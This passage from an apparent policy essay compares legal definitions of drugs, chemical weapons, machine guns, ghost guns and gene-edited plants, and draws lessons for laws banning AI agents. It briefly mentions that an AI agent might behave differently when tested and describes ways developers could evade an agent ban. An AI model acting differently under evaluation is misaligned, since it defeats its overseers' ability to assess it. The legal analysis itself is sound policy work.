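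The Supreme Court considered the Act in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had supplied a video shop in Virginia with stimulant powders sold as "bath salts". The trial judge told the jury that it had to find that McFadden intended people to consume them, but not that he knew they were controlled. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Prosecutors can prove the necessary knowledge in two ways:

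- The defendant knew that the law controlled the substance, even without knowing what the substance was.
- The defendant knew what the substance was, including the features that made it an analogue, even without knowing that it was illegal.

The Court added that a requirement to prove knowledge reduces concerns about vagueness. This requirement protects a courier who does not know what is in the package, but it gives less protection to a chemist who designs a molecule to avoid the schedules, because the chemist knows its structure and expected effect.

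Prosecutors favour class bans partly because they don't have to prove that a substance is similar to a controlled drug. Civil rights groups told GAO that this removes an important defence, since a court could convict someone over a harmless substance.

### Effect on the user

The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines substances by their effect, whatever their molecular structure. It bans the production and supply of any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The Act therefore covers a new molecule with that effect from the day someone makes it. Possession for personal use is generally lawful outside prison.

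Coffee and beer also fit that description, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, medicines and food. It also exempts drugs that an older law already controls, along with some medical work and approved research. A law that defines drugs by their effect therefore still needs a list, but of lawful substances instead of banned ones.

A substance's effects are harder to prove than its structure. Before the Act passed, the government's drug advisers warned that only human experience could settle whether a substance was psychoactive, but prosecutors cannot ask volunteers to take an unknown drug. The government instead relied on tests of whether a substance activates certain receptors in cells, and on expert opinion.

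Lawyers also disputed what counted as a psychoactive effect and what counted as a medicine. The advisers concluded in 2016 that "poppers", which widen blood vessels, lay outside the Act because they affected the brain only indirectly. In *R v Rochester* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that indirect effects count, which made the legal status of poppers uncertain again. In 2017, two prosecutions over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed after defendants argued that it was an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal later rejected this argument for gas sold for recreation.

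The Home Office's November 2018 review found that the Act had largely ended open sales in shops. Use of these substances had fallen among adults, especially young adults. But street dealers had taken over much of the supply, and the review found no comparable improvement among homeless people and other vulnerable users. Parliament had also brought many synthetic cannabinoids under the older drugs law in 2016, so it is difficult to separate the effects of the two changes.

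A 2019 US bill proposed a narrower definition by effect. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would have put "mu opioid receptor agonists" in Schedule I, meaning drugs that activate the receptor on which morphine acts. It would have covered nitazenes and orphines without new legislation. But morphine and many other prescribed painkillers also activate the receptor, so the law would have needed exemptions for them.

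### The cost to research

Researchers object that a class ban puts substances in Schedule I before anyone has studied them, then makes them harder to study. A scientist who wants to work with a Schedule I drug may need approval from a university, a state, DEA and the Food and Drug Administration. Health officials and research groups told GAO that the whole process could take more than a year, although the federal part took a median of about two months. DEA replied that it had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study fentanyl-related substances, but that figure excludes anyone the paperwork discouraged from applying.

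Some substances in a dangerous class turn out to be promising. NIDA's *NIH researchers discover pain-relieving drug with minimal addictive properties* reports that a new opioid from the long-abandoned nitazene family relieved pain in laboratory animals without suppressing their breathing. The evidence comes only from animals, so the drug may still fail in people. The U.S. Congress' *Nitazene Control Act* (2025), a bill to place all nitazenes in Schedule I, could make it harder to learn whether the drug works.

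Congress answered some of these complaints in the 2025 fentanyl law, which changed the rules for research on all Schedule I drugs. A scientist already registered for Schedule I or II research can start a project 30 days after notifying DEA if the project has funding from certain federal agencies or approval as a drug trial. If an unregistered scientist proposes a similar project, DEA has 45 days to register the applicant or begin proceedings to refuse. When DEA adds a substance to Schedule I, scientists who are already studying it and have a Schedule I registration can continue their work if they apply within 90 days.

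Congress did not create a faster way to remove harmless substances from the class. In 2019, a group of federal agencies had recommended one that would have required DEA to act within 90 days of a finding that a substance had no abuse potential. Disputes over research have continued. SSDP, a student campaign group, warned in its statement *DEA Ignores Legal Challenge, Moves Forward With Emergency Schedule I Placement* (2026) that an emergency listing could obstruct publicly funded research on SR-17018, one of the orphines.

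### Chemical weapons: lists and a general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons worldwide. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

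Chlorine shows why a list would not be enough. Waterworks use large amounts of it, so it is not on any of the Convention's lists. But it is a chemical weapon when a helicopter crew intends to drop a cylinder of it on a town. International investigators concluded that Syrian government forces used it this way at Douma in 2018.

The Convention also has three lists, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little use except as weapons, such as sarin, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total for permitted purposes. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene. Inspectors can compare declared production of a listed chemical with what is in the tanks, whereas they could not examine every chemical plant for hostile intentions.

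The Novichok nerve agents tested this arrangement. In March 2018, attackers used one against the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. No Novichok agent was on the schedules at the time, but the general purpose criterion had banned their use as weapons since 1997. In November 2019, the Convention's members agreed to two sets of additions. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands had proposed two families of Novichok agents, and Russia had proposed a further nerve agent and a group of toxic carbamates. These first additions to the schedules took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack, and brought the agents under the rules on declaration and inspection.

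The criterion's strength depends on how tightly its permitted purposes are limited. In 2002, Russian forces ended a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol that contained fentanyl derivatives, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could describe this as law enforcement, which is a permitted purpose. In 2021, the Convention's members decided by majority vote that using such aerosols does not qualify as law enforcement.

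### Applying these definitions to agents

A class definition for AI might cover every agent trained on rewards given at the end of tasks longer than an hour. It would include the coding agent among the five test systems but not the search-driven predictor, just as the fentanyl class does not include nitazenes. Developers could easily find this substitute, because researchers have already published many ways to combine a model with a search program.

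A ban on this class of agents would also be harder to enforce than a drug ban. A chemist can identify crotonyl fentanyl from the powder alone, whereas someone inspecting an AI agent would need the developer's training records. A similarity test would add disputes about which features of an agent matter. Requiring prosecutors to prove knowledge, as in *McFadden*, could protect a customer who unknowingly ran a prohibited agent, but it would rarely protect the developer who wrote the reward code.

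Defining banned AI agents by their effects would set a capability threshold, so Cohen's objection to safety tests would apply. British prosecutors, by contrast, can test a drug on cells without giving it to anyone.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most useful model, because a broad prohibition could cover new agent designs while a list specified what developers should declare and inspectors should check. The Convention also requires the types and quantities of chemicals to fit a permitted purpose. A similar requirement could limit a research exemption for AI agents, because an inspector can compare a project's scale with its stated aim. For example, a laboratory that claimed to be studying one small agent in isolation would struggle to justify a thousand copies with internet access.

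## Machine guns, bump stocks and convertible weapons

Since 1934, US federal law has defined a machine gun by how its trigger works, and the core of that definition has not changed. It is easy to apply to most weapons, because an examiner can hold the trigger down and see whether the gun keeps firing. But accessory makers found a way to make guns fire almost as fast without meeting the definition. Other American laws define weapons by a list of features, or by how easily someone could convert them.

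### A single function of the trigger

Under the National Firearms Act, a machine gun is a weapon that shoots "automatically more than one shot" by "a single function of the trigger". The definition also covers weapons that someone can readily restore to fire this way, and parts designed to convert other weapons into machine guns. A military M16 in automatic mode keeps firing while the shooter holds the trigger down. A semi-automatic rifle loads the next cartridge by itself, but the shooter must work the trigger again for each shot.

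A bump stock replaces the part of a semi-automatic rifle that rests against the shoulder. It lets the rifle slide back and forth with the recoil, so the trigger repeatedly bumps against the shooter's still finger. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun law, decided more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. In October 2017, a gunman using bump stocks killed 58 people in Las Vegas and wounded more than 500 within minutes. ATF reversed its position the next year and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender their bump stocks. Michael Cargill, an owner, surrendered two and sued over the change.

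The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Cargill in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, read "function of the trigger" as the physical movement of the trigger needed to fire. With a bump stock, the trigger still has to reset before every shot, so each shot has its own function of the trigger. The device only shortens the time between shots, as a very fast finger would.

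The majority added that a bump stock does not make a rifle fire "automatically", because the shooter must keep pushing the rifle forward with the right amount of force. It compared the rifle with a shotgun that fires repeatedly while the user holds the trigger down and works a pump by hand. ATF had already accepted that this shotgun was not automatic.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent focuses on what the shooter does rather than how the trigger moves. The shooter pulls the trigger once and then keeps pressing, backwards with an M16 or forwards with a bump stock, and in both cases a single act starts continuous fire. The dissent also has good historical evidence, since the president of the National Rifle Association, who proposed the phrase "a single function of the trigger" to Congress in 1934, treated it as meaning a single pull.

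The majority's best reply is that a skilled shooter can bump fire an ordinary rifle without any accessory. If one pull followed by steady pressure is a single function of the trigger, that rifle should be a machine gun too, which nobody in the case believed. Sotomayor answers that bump firing by hand takes far more strength and control than with a bump stock. That is true, but the definition doesn't specify how much a device may help the shooter.

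Justice Samuel Alito, who joined the majority, conceded that the Congress that wrote the definition would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. But he thought the text was clear and that only Congress could change it. The majority also denied that its reading made the law useless, noting that the law still covered every traditional machine gun.

Drafters of an AI law should expect some judges to read it the same way. If a statute banned agents that take more than 100 actions on a single instruction, a developer could have the scaffold send the model a new instruction before every action. Under the *Cargill* majority's approach, the agent would be lawful because each action would have its own instruction, while under the dissent's approach the ban would apply because the user gave only one. The statute could settle the matter by counting only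 instructions that a person gives.

### A definition by rate of fire

The majority pointed out that Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire. The dissent gives figures for how such a definition would sort the weapons:

| Weapon and shooter | Rounds per minute |
|---|---|
| AR-15-style semi-automatic rifle, ordinary shooter | About 60 |
| The same rifle, professional sport shooter | Up to 180 |
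| The same rifle with a bump stock | 400 to 800 |
| M16 in automatic mode | 700 to 950 |

A limit of 300 rounds per minute would cover the M16 and the bump stock but not the sport shooter. It would also cover new devices without an argument about triggers. ATF has had to classify such devices one by one, including motorised devices that work the trigger and "forced reset triggers", which push the trigger back after each shot. Cargill's own lawyer said forced reset triggers were among the "harder cases" under the existing wording.

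But a rate-of-fire limit would have the usual difficulties of a capability threshold. The rate depends on the shooter as well as the gun. If the limit applied to the rate the most skilled shooter could reach, it might ban ordinary semi-automatic rifles, because people can bump fire those too. If it applied to an average shooter's rate, manufacturers would dispute who was average and how much practice the tester could have. If the limit were 300 rounds per minute, a manufacturer could also slow an automatic weapon to 299 and sell it lawfully.

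Bills introduced after the Las Vegas shooting took a middle course and banned devices "designed" to "accelerate the rate of fire" of a semi-automatic rifle. This wording would have covered bump stocks regardless of how the trigger moved, but not a skilled shooter using an unmodified rifle. None had become law by the time of the *Cargill* decision. About 15 states and Washington, D.C. had their own bump stock bans. According to the ABA Journal, David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, which supports gun control, thought most of these bans would survive. He thought the bans at risk were those in a handful of states whose laws mirror the federal definition of a machine gun.

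### The assault weapons ban of 1994

Congress used a list of features in the federal assault weapons ban, which ran from September 1994 to September 2004. The law named certain models and also set a general test. It banned a semi-automatic rifle that could take a detachable magazine if the rifle had at least two of five features:

- a folding or telescoping stock
- a pistol grip that protrudes conspicuously
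- a bayonet mount
- a flash suppressor, or a threaded barrel that could take one
- a grenade launcher

An inspector could apply this test by looking at the rifle. Manufacturers could also comply easily, by keeping the pistol grip and leaving off the bayonet mount and flash suppressor. The resulting rifle fired the same ammunition at the same speed. The gunmaker Intratec made small changes to a banned pistol and sold it as the AB-10, a name widely understood to mean "after ban".

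The law also banned new magazines that held more than ten rounds. That limit was harder to design around because it restricted how many shots someone could fire before reloading. But owners could keep and resell guns and magazines made before the ban, including millions of the larger magazines.

Christopher Koper, Daniel Woods and Jeffrey Roth evaluated the ban for the US Justice Department in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (2004). In the cities they studied, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by between 17 and 72 per cent. However, criminals had used assault weapons in only about 2 to 8 per cent of gun crimes before the ban. If the share was 5 per cent and fell by half, the ban would have kept assault weapons out of one gun crime in 40, and the criminal might have used another gun instead. They found that steady or rising use of other guns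 with large magazines offset the decline through at least the late 1990s, and they could not clearly credit the ban with any of the fall in gun violence in those years.

Later researchers have looked mainly at mass shootings, where large magazines probably matter more. Charles DiMaggio and colleagues reported in 2019 that deaths in mass shootings were lower while the ban was in force. Such shootings are rare, so the results depend heavily on which incidents a researcher counts and what else changed in the same years. RAND, which reviews gun policy research, rates the evidence on how assault weapons bans affect mass shootings as inconclusive.

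States continue to pass assault weapons bans. In June 2026, a judge blocked Virginia's new ban six days before it was due to take effect, finding that it probably conflicted with the state constitution, according to JURIST's *State judge blocks Virginia assault weapons ban days before taking effect* (2026).

A ban on listed features works only if removing them makes the product less dangerous, and removing an agent's ability to coordinate sub-agents would not do that either.

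### What counts as ready conversion

A manufacturer can also avoid a legal definition by selling a product that doesn't quite meet it and leaving the customer to finish the product. The Gun Control Act of 1968 addresses this by including in its definition of a firearm any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile by an explosion. Manufacturers must mark firearms with serial numbers, and licensed dealers must run background checks on buyers.

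When Congress passed the Act, few people could afford the equipment to make a reliable gun at home. Cheaper technology, including 3D printing and stronger plastics, later let companies sell kits of parts for home assembly. Some sellers argued that a kit was not a firearm, and sold kits without serial numbers or background checks. Without serial numbers, the finished "ghost guns" were hard to trace. Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 ghost guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022, ATF issued a rule applying the Act to kits that buyers can readily turn into working guns.

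The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Neil Gorsuch interpreted "readily" using an example from the Act, which lists starter guns (used to fire blanks at races) as firearms. A person without special knowledge can convert a starter gun in less than an hour with ordinary tools, so anything no harder to convert must also count as "readily" convertible.

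The Court then compared the starter gun with a kit called "Buy Build Shoot". In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit made a working pistol from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and public videos. Finishing the kit took no more time, effort, expertise or specialised equipment than converting a starter gun, so the kit met the legal test.

Gorsuch also had to explain how a box of parts could be a "weapon". He wrote that people often use the name of a finished object for an unfinished one when its purpose is obvious, as when someone says they bought a table from IKEA, though it still needs hours of assembly. Thomas, dissenting, noted that a 1938 law had covered "any part or parts" of a firearm, whereas the 1968 Act covers only a few specified parts, such as the frame. In his view, the majority had rewritten the statute to cover unfinished parts.

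The decision did not settle exactly which kits the Act covers. The challengers had argued that it covers none, so the Court needed to find only one covered kit to reject their argument. Gorsuch compared the remaining problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. Justice Brett Kavanaugh worried that a company acting in good faith might not know whether the Act covered its product, and noted that for most of these offences the government must prove that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Sotomayor thought the problem was smaller, since a manufacturer in doubt can ask ATF to classify a product before selling it.

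ATF's rule explains "readily" in more detail than the Act does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), a process qualifies if it is fairly efficient, quick and easy, even if a faster one exists. The factors include the expertise and equipment needed, the availability of parts, the expense, how much of the product has to change and whether it would still work afterwards.

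A broad conversion test can also cover ordinary products. The challengers in *VanDerStok* warned that ATF might next treat the common AR-15 as a machine gun because people can convert it into one. The Court answered that the machine gun law is a separate statute with different wording, and the government said it had never taken the position that AR-15s are machine guns.

### California's law on convertible pistols

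California has gone further and restricted a pistol because of how easily someone could turn it into a machine gun. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, AB 1127, in October 2025 (Contra Costa News' *Governor Newsom Signs Law Banning Glock Pistols in California* (2025)). Since 1 July 2026, licensed dealers in the state may not sell a "machinegun-convertible pistol", with some exceptions. A pistol has to meet two conditions to count as one, according to the official digest that CalMatters reproduces:

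- It is semi-automatic and has a cruciform trigger bar, an internal part with a cross-shaped section.
- Someone can readily convert it into a machine gun "by hand or with common household tools" by attaching a device called a pistol converter.

An inspector can check for the trigger bar by examining one example of each model. The conversion condition needs a practical test, but it limits the tools the tester may use. An analysis for the California Legislature refers to a state regulation that defines "common household tools". The condition is therefore clearer than one that says only "readily".

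Naming the part makes the law easier to apply but also easier to avoid. A pistol without a cruciform trigger bar would be outside the law even if it were just as easy to convert. A manufacturer can also comply as the law's supporters want, by redesigning the pistol so that converters no longer work. Everytown, the campaign group that sponsored the bill, says in *AB 1127 Stops the Spread of DIY Machine Guns in California* that dealers could then sell the pistol again if it met California's other rules. Dealers may still sell convertible pistols to the police, and may sell any they acquired before 2026.

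Opponents argue that federal law already restricts converters and the guns people make with them, so California's law punishes lawful buyers for other people's crimes. *California's AB 1127*, from the Congressional Sportsmen's Foundation, calls the law a "backdoor" ban on a common type of handgun. *FPC Moves to Block California's Glock Ban*, from the Firearms Policy Coalition, says it covers nearly every Glock and Glock-style pistol on the market.

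California's law was still in force after its first challenges. Gun-rights groups and other plaintiffs agreed with the state to end one lawsuit in April 2026, before the law took effect (Firearms Policy Coalition's *Jaymes v. Bonta*). The Justice Department (2026) sued the state on 1 July, arguing that it cannot ban the sale of handguns in common use. A judge soon refused the department's request to halt the law (Edwards's *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion* (2026)). In August, gun-rights groups asked for an injunction in a separate case, *Renna v. Bonta* (HuntingLife's *SAF Files Motion for Preliminary Injunction in CA Glock Ban Lawsuit* (2026)).

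Courts have ruled differently on similar laws elsewhere. A court left Maryland's law in effect, according to CBS News' *Maryland's attorney general praises court ruling keeping state's "Glock ban" in effect*. In Connecticut, federal judge Kari Dooley blocked the state's law on 30 September 2026, the day before it would have applied to newly made pistols. Her main criticism, quoted by Hutchison (2026) in *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho*, was that the state could not explain why a pistol made that day needed no regulation but an identical one made 24 hours later did. The ruling is temporary, and Connecticut is still defending the law.

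These cases depend on the constitutional right to bear arms, which does not protect AI developers. Dooley's criticism could still apply to a legislature that banned an agent design but exempted every model already on sale. The legislature would need a reason for the exemption other than convenience.

### Putting the conversion questions to software

The factors in the firearms cases suggest questions to ask about an AI system that is lawful as sold. The answers depend heavily on whether someone adds a scaffold to the system or retrains the model.

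| Question | Adding a scaffold or search program | Retraining the model on reward |
|---|---|---|
| How long does it take? | Minutes to days | Days to months |
| What skill does it need? | Ordinary programming | Experience of training models |
| What equipment does it need? | A computer and access to the model | Many AI chips and a copy of the weights, or a training service |
| Are the other parts available? | Often, as open-source software | Only if the customer can find or build suitable tasks and reward code |
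| What does it cost? | Little beyond running the model | Potentially a great deal |
| How much of the product changes? | None of the weights | Some or all of the weights |
| Does the result work? | Only if the model predicts well enough | Only if the training succeeds |

A capable text predictor is readily convertible into an agent by the starter-gun standard, because a programmer could add a published scaffold in less than an hour. The same is true of nearly all general-purpose language models, so a statute that used the firearms test unchanged would cover the chatbot among the five test systems as well as the search-driven predictor. Whether a converted gun works is a simple question, because it either fires or does not. Almost any model can run in a loop, but only some can finish a long task, so a narrower statute would have to specify what the converted system must be able to do.

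Conversion costs also work differently for software because the result can be copied. Someone who converts 1,000 pistols has to do the work 1,000 times, but someone who spends $1 million retraining a model can then copy the resulting agent for almost nothing. A high cost therefore offers little protection once one person has paid it and published the weights. A regulator should ask what the first conversion costs and whether others could copy the result.

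A model can also become easier to convert without itself changing. Home gun-making took decades to become cheap, but a coding agent can already write a scaffold for a customer who cannot program. Converting a model might take an expert when it goes on sale but only a short request to a coding agent a year later. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers could respond by changing what customers may do with the model, but a developer that has published them could not. Legislators would therefore have to decide whether to judge ease of conversion at the model's release or when someone converts it.

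A regulator could copy ATF's 21-minute trial by giving the model and a list of public tools to a programmer who has never used the model, and timing the conversion. But if the conversion succeeded, the programmer would have built the prohibited agent. The regulator would need to contain that agent, and Cohen's objection to testing dangerous agents would apply to this test too.

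## Genetically modified organisms defined by technique

The American definition of a machine gun has kept its core since 1934, but a European definition based on technique ran into problems within two decades. EU law regulates genetically modified organisms (GMOs) according to the technique used to alter them. Gene editing, which developed mostly after the law passed, can produce a plant with the same DNA as one from ordinary breeding. The law treated the two plants differently even though inspectors could not tell them apart.

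### The 2001 definition and its exemption

The EU's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) defines a GMO as an organism whose genetic material has been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally". It has an open-ended list of techniques that count as genetic modification, such as inserting DNA prepared outside the organism. Another list exempts the products of certain techniques, including mutagenesis, the deliberate creation of mutations.

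For decades, mutagenesis had meant exposing seeds or pollen to radiation or chemicals and keeping the few useful plants that resulted. Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place. Typically, an enzyme cuts the DNA there, and the cell deletes, adds or replaces a few nucleotides, the units of DNA, as it repairs the cut. Developers may insert foreign DNA to produce the enzyme, then breed that DNA out, so the finished plant may differ from its parent by a single nucleotide.

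| Technique | Change to the DNA | Status after the 2018 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation or chemicals | Many random changes | GMO, but exempt |
| Transgenesis | A gene from a species that could not cross with the plant | Regulated GMO |
| Gene editing | Changes at chosen places | Regulated GMO |

### The ruling of July 2018

A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, and eight associations wanted France to stop exempting mutagenesis and to ban herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape made with it. The French government answered that any risk came from how farmers grew the crop, and that edits resembled natural mutations. France's highest administrative court asked the European Court of Justice what the exemption covered.

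The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2018) held that all the mutagenesis techniques in dispute produce GMOs, because they alter DNA in ways that do not occur naturally. The Court read the Directive's exemption for mutagenesis strictly because it was an exception to a protective rule. The word "mutagenesis" did not make clear which techniques legislators had meant, so the Court relied on the Directive's preamble, which referred to techniques with a long safety record. It concluded that the exemption did not cover techniques that had appeared, or mostly developed, since 2001.

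The Court also relied on precaution. It reasoned that editing might carry risks similar to those of inserting a foreign gene, because editing could have the same effects and could produce new varieties much faster and in greater numbers than random mutagenesis.

One advantage of the definition was that it brought the new technique under regulation without new legislation, because it was broad and its exemption narrow. Under a list of named drugs, by contrast, a new molecule is lawful until someone lists it.

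But a plant's legal status now depended partly on the age of the technique used to alter it. EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes the plant scientist Stefan Jansson on an edited cabbage he was growing: "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO." A plant with one edited letter of DNA needed authorisation, even though a plant with many random mutations from radiation did not.

### What a laboratory can prove

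When a transgene is inserted into a plant's DNA, the two meet at a junction that is very unlikely to form again in another plant. Laboratories can detect even small amounts of the modified plant in food by copying a short stretch of DNA across this junction millions of times. By 2023, they had validated such tests for 89 genetic modifications, according to *Detection of food and feed plant products obtained by targeted mutagenesis* (2023), a report by the European Network of GMO Laboratories.

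An edited plant may contain no foreign DNA, and so no junction between foreign DNA and the plant's own. A laboratory that knows which change to look for can often find it but may be unable to prove how it arose, because no test can distinguish two plants with identical DNA. The European Network of GMO Laboratories gives the example of rice in which editing produced the same changes to a herbicide-resistance gene that natural varieties already had.

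Natural mutation makes proof even harder. In thale cress, a small plant that geneticists use as a model, each DNA letter has about a seven in a billion chance of mutating in one generation, which adds up to about 175 new mutations for every 100 plants. A prosecutor would have to show that none of the world's unedited plants had the change in question, and no database covers them all. The laboratories warn that their conclusions about such a change "may not be court-proof".

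Some edits are easier to detect than others. A deletion of several thousand DNA letters can be distinctive enough to identify, and in a pure sample, such as a whole potato, other genetic markers may link the plant to a known edited variety. Edits are much harder to identify in mixed grain and processed food. Port inspectors also have to deal with edited crops from countries that do not regulate them, and may not have been told what to look for.

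The ruling caused trouble for honest developers too. To sell a GMO in the EU, a developer has to supply a test that identifies it and no other plant, but for some edited plants no such test is possible.

### Replacing the technique with a count

In 2021, the Commission concluded that the GMO rules were unsuitable for some edited plants, and in July 2023 it proposed to treat many of them as conventional plants. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 4 December 2025, according to Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*. Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026.

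The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis, or by inserting DNA that breeders could have introduced through crossing. It puts them in two categories. Category 1 plants are exempt from the GMO rules because they could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Category 2 plants still need authorisation. To qualify for category 1, a plant must meet these conditions:

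- **Small additions.** A targeted substitution or insertion may involve at most 20 letters, but a deletion may be of any length.
- **Few changes per gene.** A sequence that codes for a protein may contain at most three of these targeted changes.
- **Longer sequences from relatives.** Longer insertions must come from plants that breeders could cross with the crop. They may not interrupt one of the plant's own genes unless the result already occurs among those relatives.
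- **A limit on the total.** There may be at most 20 changes per monoploid genome, meaning per basic set of chromosomes.
- **No excluded trait.** The developer must not have intended the changes to make the plant tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2023) originally set the limit at 20 changes from the parent plant, whatever the species. The final limit rises with the number of genome copies. If each copy adds 20, a plant with two copies may have up to 40 changes, and bread wheat, which has six, may have up to 120. The annex does not specify whether the same edit in both copies of a gene counts once or twice, and the answer could decide a plant's category.

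### The dispute over the number 20

Scientists disagreed about whether these criteria were a sound test of equivalence. ENSSER (2023), a network of scientists, criticized the proposal as one-sided and said it ignored critical expertise. The French food safety agency, ANSES (2024), questioned the scientific basis of the criteria and wanted the law to consider possible risks from category 1 plants. Its EU counterpart, EFSA, examined these objections and concluded that spontaneous mutation and random mutagenesis produce plants with the types and numbers of changes that the proposal allowed.

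The two sides were partly answering different questions. At the mutation rate for thale cress, a plant line gains about 1.75 new mutations per generation and reaches 20 in about 12 generations, so 20 changes are not unusual. But two DNA letters chosen in advance would both mutate in the same generation only about once in 20 quadrillion cases, if mutations are independent. Gene editing can make both changes at once. Conventional breeders can combine useful mutations by crossing plants, but they have to find those mutations first.

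The number of changes also does not measure danger. The laboratories' report describes a line of rice that grew normally despite having more than 54,000 new DNA variants after tissue culture and eight rounds of self-fertilisation. A single change in the right gene, however, can make a plant resistant to a herbicide. The limit of 20 is therefore a defensible rough test of what breeding could produce but a weak test of safety. The separate exclusion covers two traits that worried legislators, herbicide tolerance and insecticide production, regardless of the number of changes.

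A breeder can also exceed the limit lawfully. If two category 1 plants each have the maximum number of changes, at different places in their DNA, the breeder can cross them and select offspring with more than the maximum. These offspring stay in category 1 without a new check. This fits the law's logic, since crossing is conventional breeding, but it means the limit applies to each round of editing, not to the plant farmers eventually grow.

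### Canada and the United States

Canada avoided the problem by regulating plants with novel traits, whatever technique the developer used. A trait can trigger an assessment if it is new to the crop in Canada and could affect the environment. Herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape produced by chemical mutagenesis therefore needs an assessment just as a transgenic variety does, whereas the EU exempts the mutagenesis variety from its GMO rules. In 2023, the Canadian Food Inspection Agency confirmed that gene editing alone does not trigger an assessment.

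Canada's rule has survived technical change better than the EU's because it does not mention technique. However, it is harder to know in advance whether the rule applies, since a developer must judge whether a trait is new enough and could do harm. A conventional breeder may also have to pay for an assessment that competitors elsewhere avoid. Like a capability threshold, the rule depends on testing what the product does. But a regulator can study a trait by growing a few plants in an isolated field, and plants do not change their behavior when they are being tested, as an AI agent might.

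Defining engineered organisms by technique has worked less well in the United States. Under rules dating from 1987, the Department of Agriculture regulated engineered plants mainly if the developer had used a plant pest or its DNA to make them. The usual tool for inserting genes was a bacterium that counts as a plant pest. The lawn-care company Scotts avoided the rules by making a herbicide-tolerant grass with a gene gun, which shoots DNA into cells. In 2011, the department accepted that the grass fell outside the rules, even though using the bacterium to add the same trait would have brought it under them.

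In 2020, the department adopted a rule based more on a plant's traits. It exempted plants with a single genetic change of a kind that conventional breeding could achieve, and developers could decide for themselves whether their plants qualified. Farming and environmental groups sued. On 2 December 2024, a federal court in California struck down the whole rule, finding that the department had not adequately justified its exemptions. The older rules then came back into force.

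The American exemption at first allowed one genetic change and the European one allows at least 20, although both are supposed to reflect what conventional breeding can do. Scientists can show that a number is plausible, but legislators still have to choose it and give reasons that a court will accept.

### The case for regulating technique

A developer always knows which technique it used, but it may not know whether a trait is novel or how a new plant will behave once it is widely grown. A rule based on technique therefore lets the developer tell clearly whether its product is covered before spending years on it.

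A technique-based rule also lets a legislature act before anyone understands the risks. European Coordination Via Campesina welcomed the ruling as a "historic victory" for small farmers in *Decision of the European Court of Justice on new GMOs* (2018). The Court's point about speed and quantity is still a good one, because a technique can increase the total risk even if each product is no more dangerous than an older one. But precaution is a better reason to start regulating a technique than to keep regulating it indefinitely, because evidence about its products accumulates.

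Some buyers also care how a product was made. They may prefer free-range eggs, for example, even if the eggs don't measurably differ from others. The new Regulation partly meets this preference by banning category 1 plants from organic farming and requiring the label "NGT-1" on seed. But bread made from edited wheat in category 1 will not need a GMO label. Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

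### Relying on the maker's records

Under the reform, regulators still need to know how a developer made a plant. Before releasing a category 1 plant, the developer must submit DNA data, describe the technique and show that no foreign DNA remains. The authority then has 30 working days to report on whether the plant qualifies. A public database will summarise the technique, and the seed label will carry an identification number linked to the database. Inspectors will check category 1 plants using documents and rely on laboratory tests only for category 2, according to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*.

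The Regulation came into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it will not apply until 17 July 2028. Until then, the old GMO rules cover edited plants. In September 2026, the European Commission was still collecting evidence for the detailed rules on what developers must prove.

A breeder could falsely describe an edited plant as conventional. Tests on the plant might never reveal this, so an investigator would need laboratory notebooks, messages or a witness. Developers of category 1 plants have little reason to lie, because they get nearly the same freedom as conventional breeders if they tell the truth. Those selling to organic farmers have more reason to lie.

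A rule about process therefore needs either a trace in the product or reliable records from the maker. The EU dropped its list of AI techniques for other reasons, but this problem would be severe for a ban on agents trained to maximise long-term reward. A file of weights has no equivalent of the junction between a transgene and the host's DNA, and a developer who admitted using the banned training would lose the whole product. The law would have to make developers keep records during training and store copies outside the company, because a developer under suspicion could invent records afterwards.

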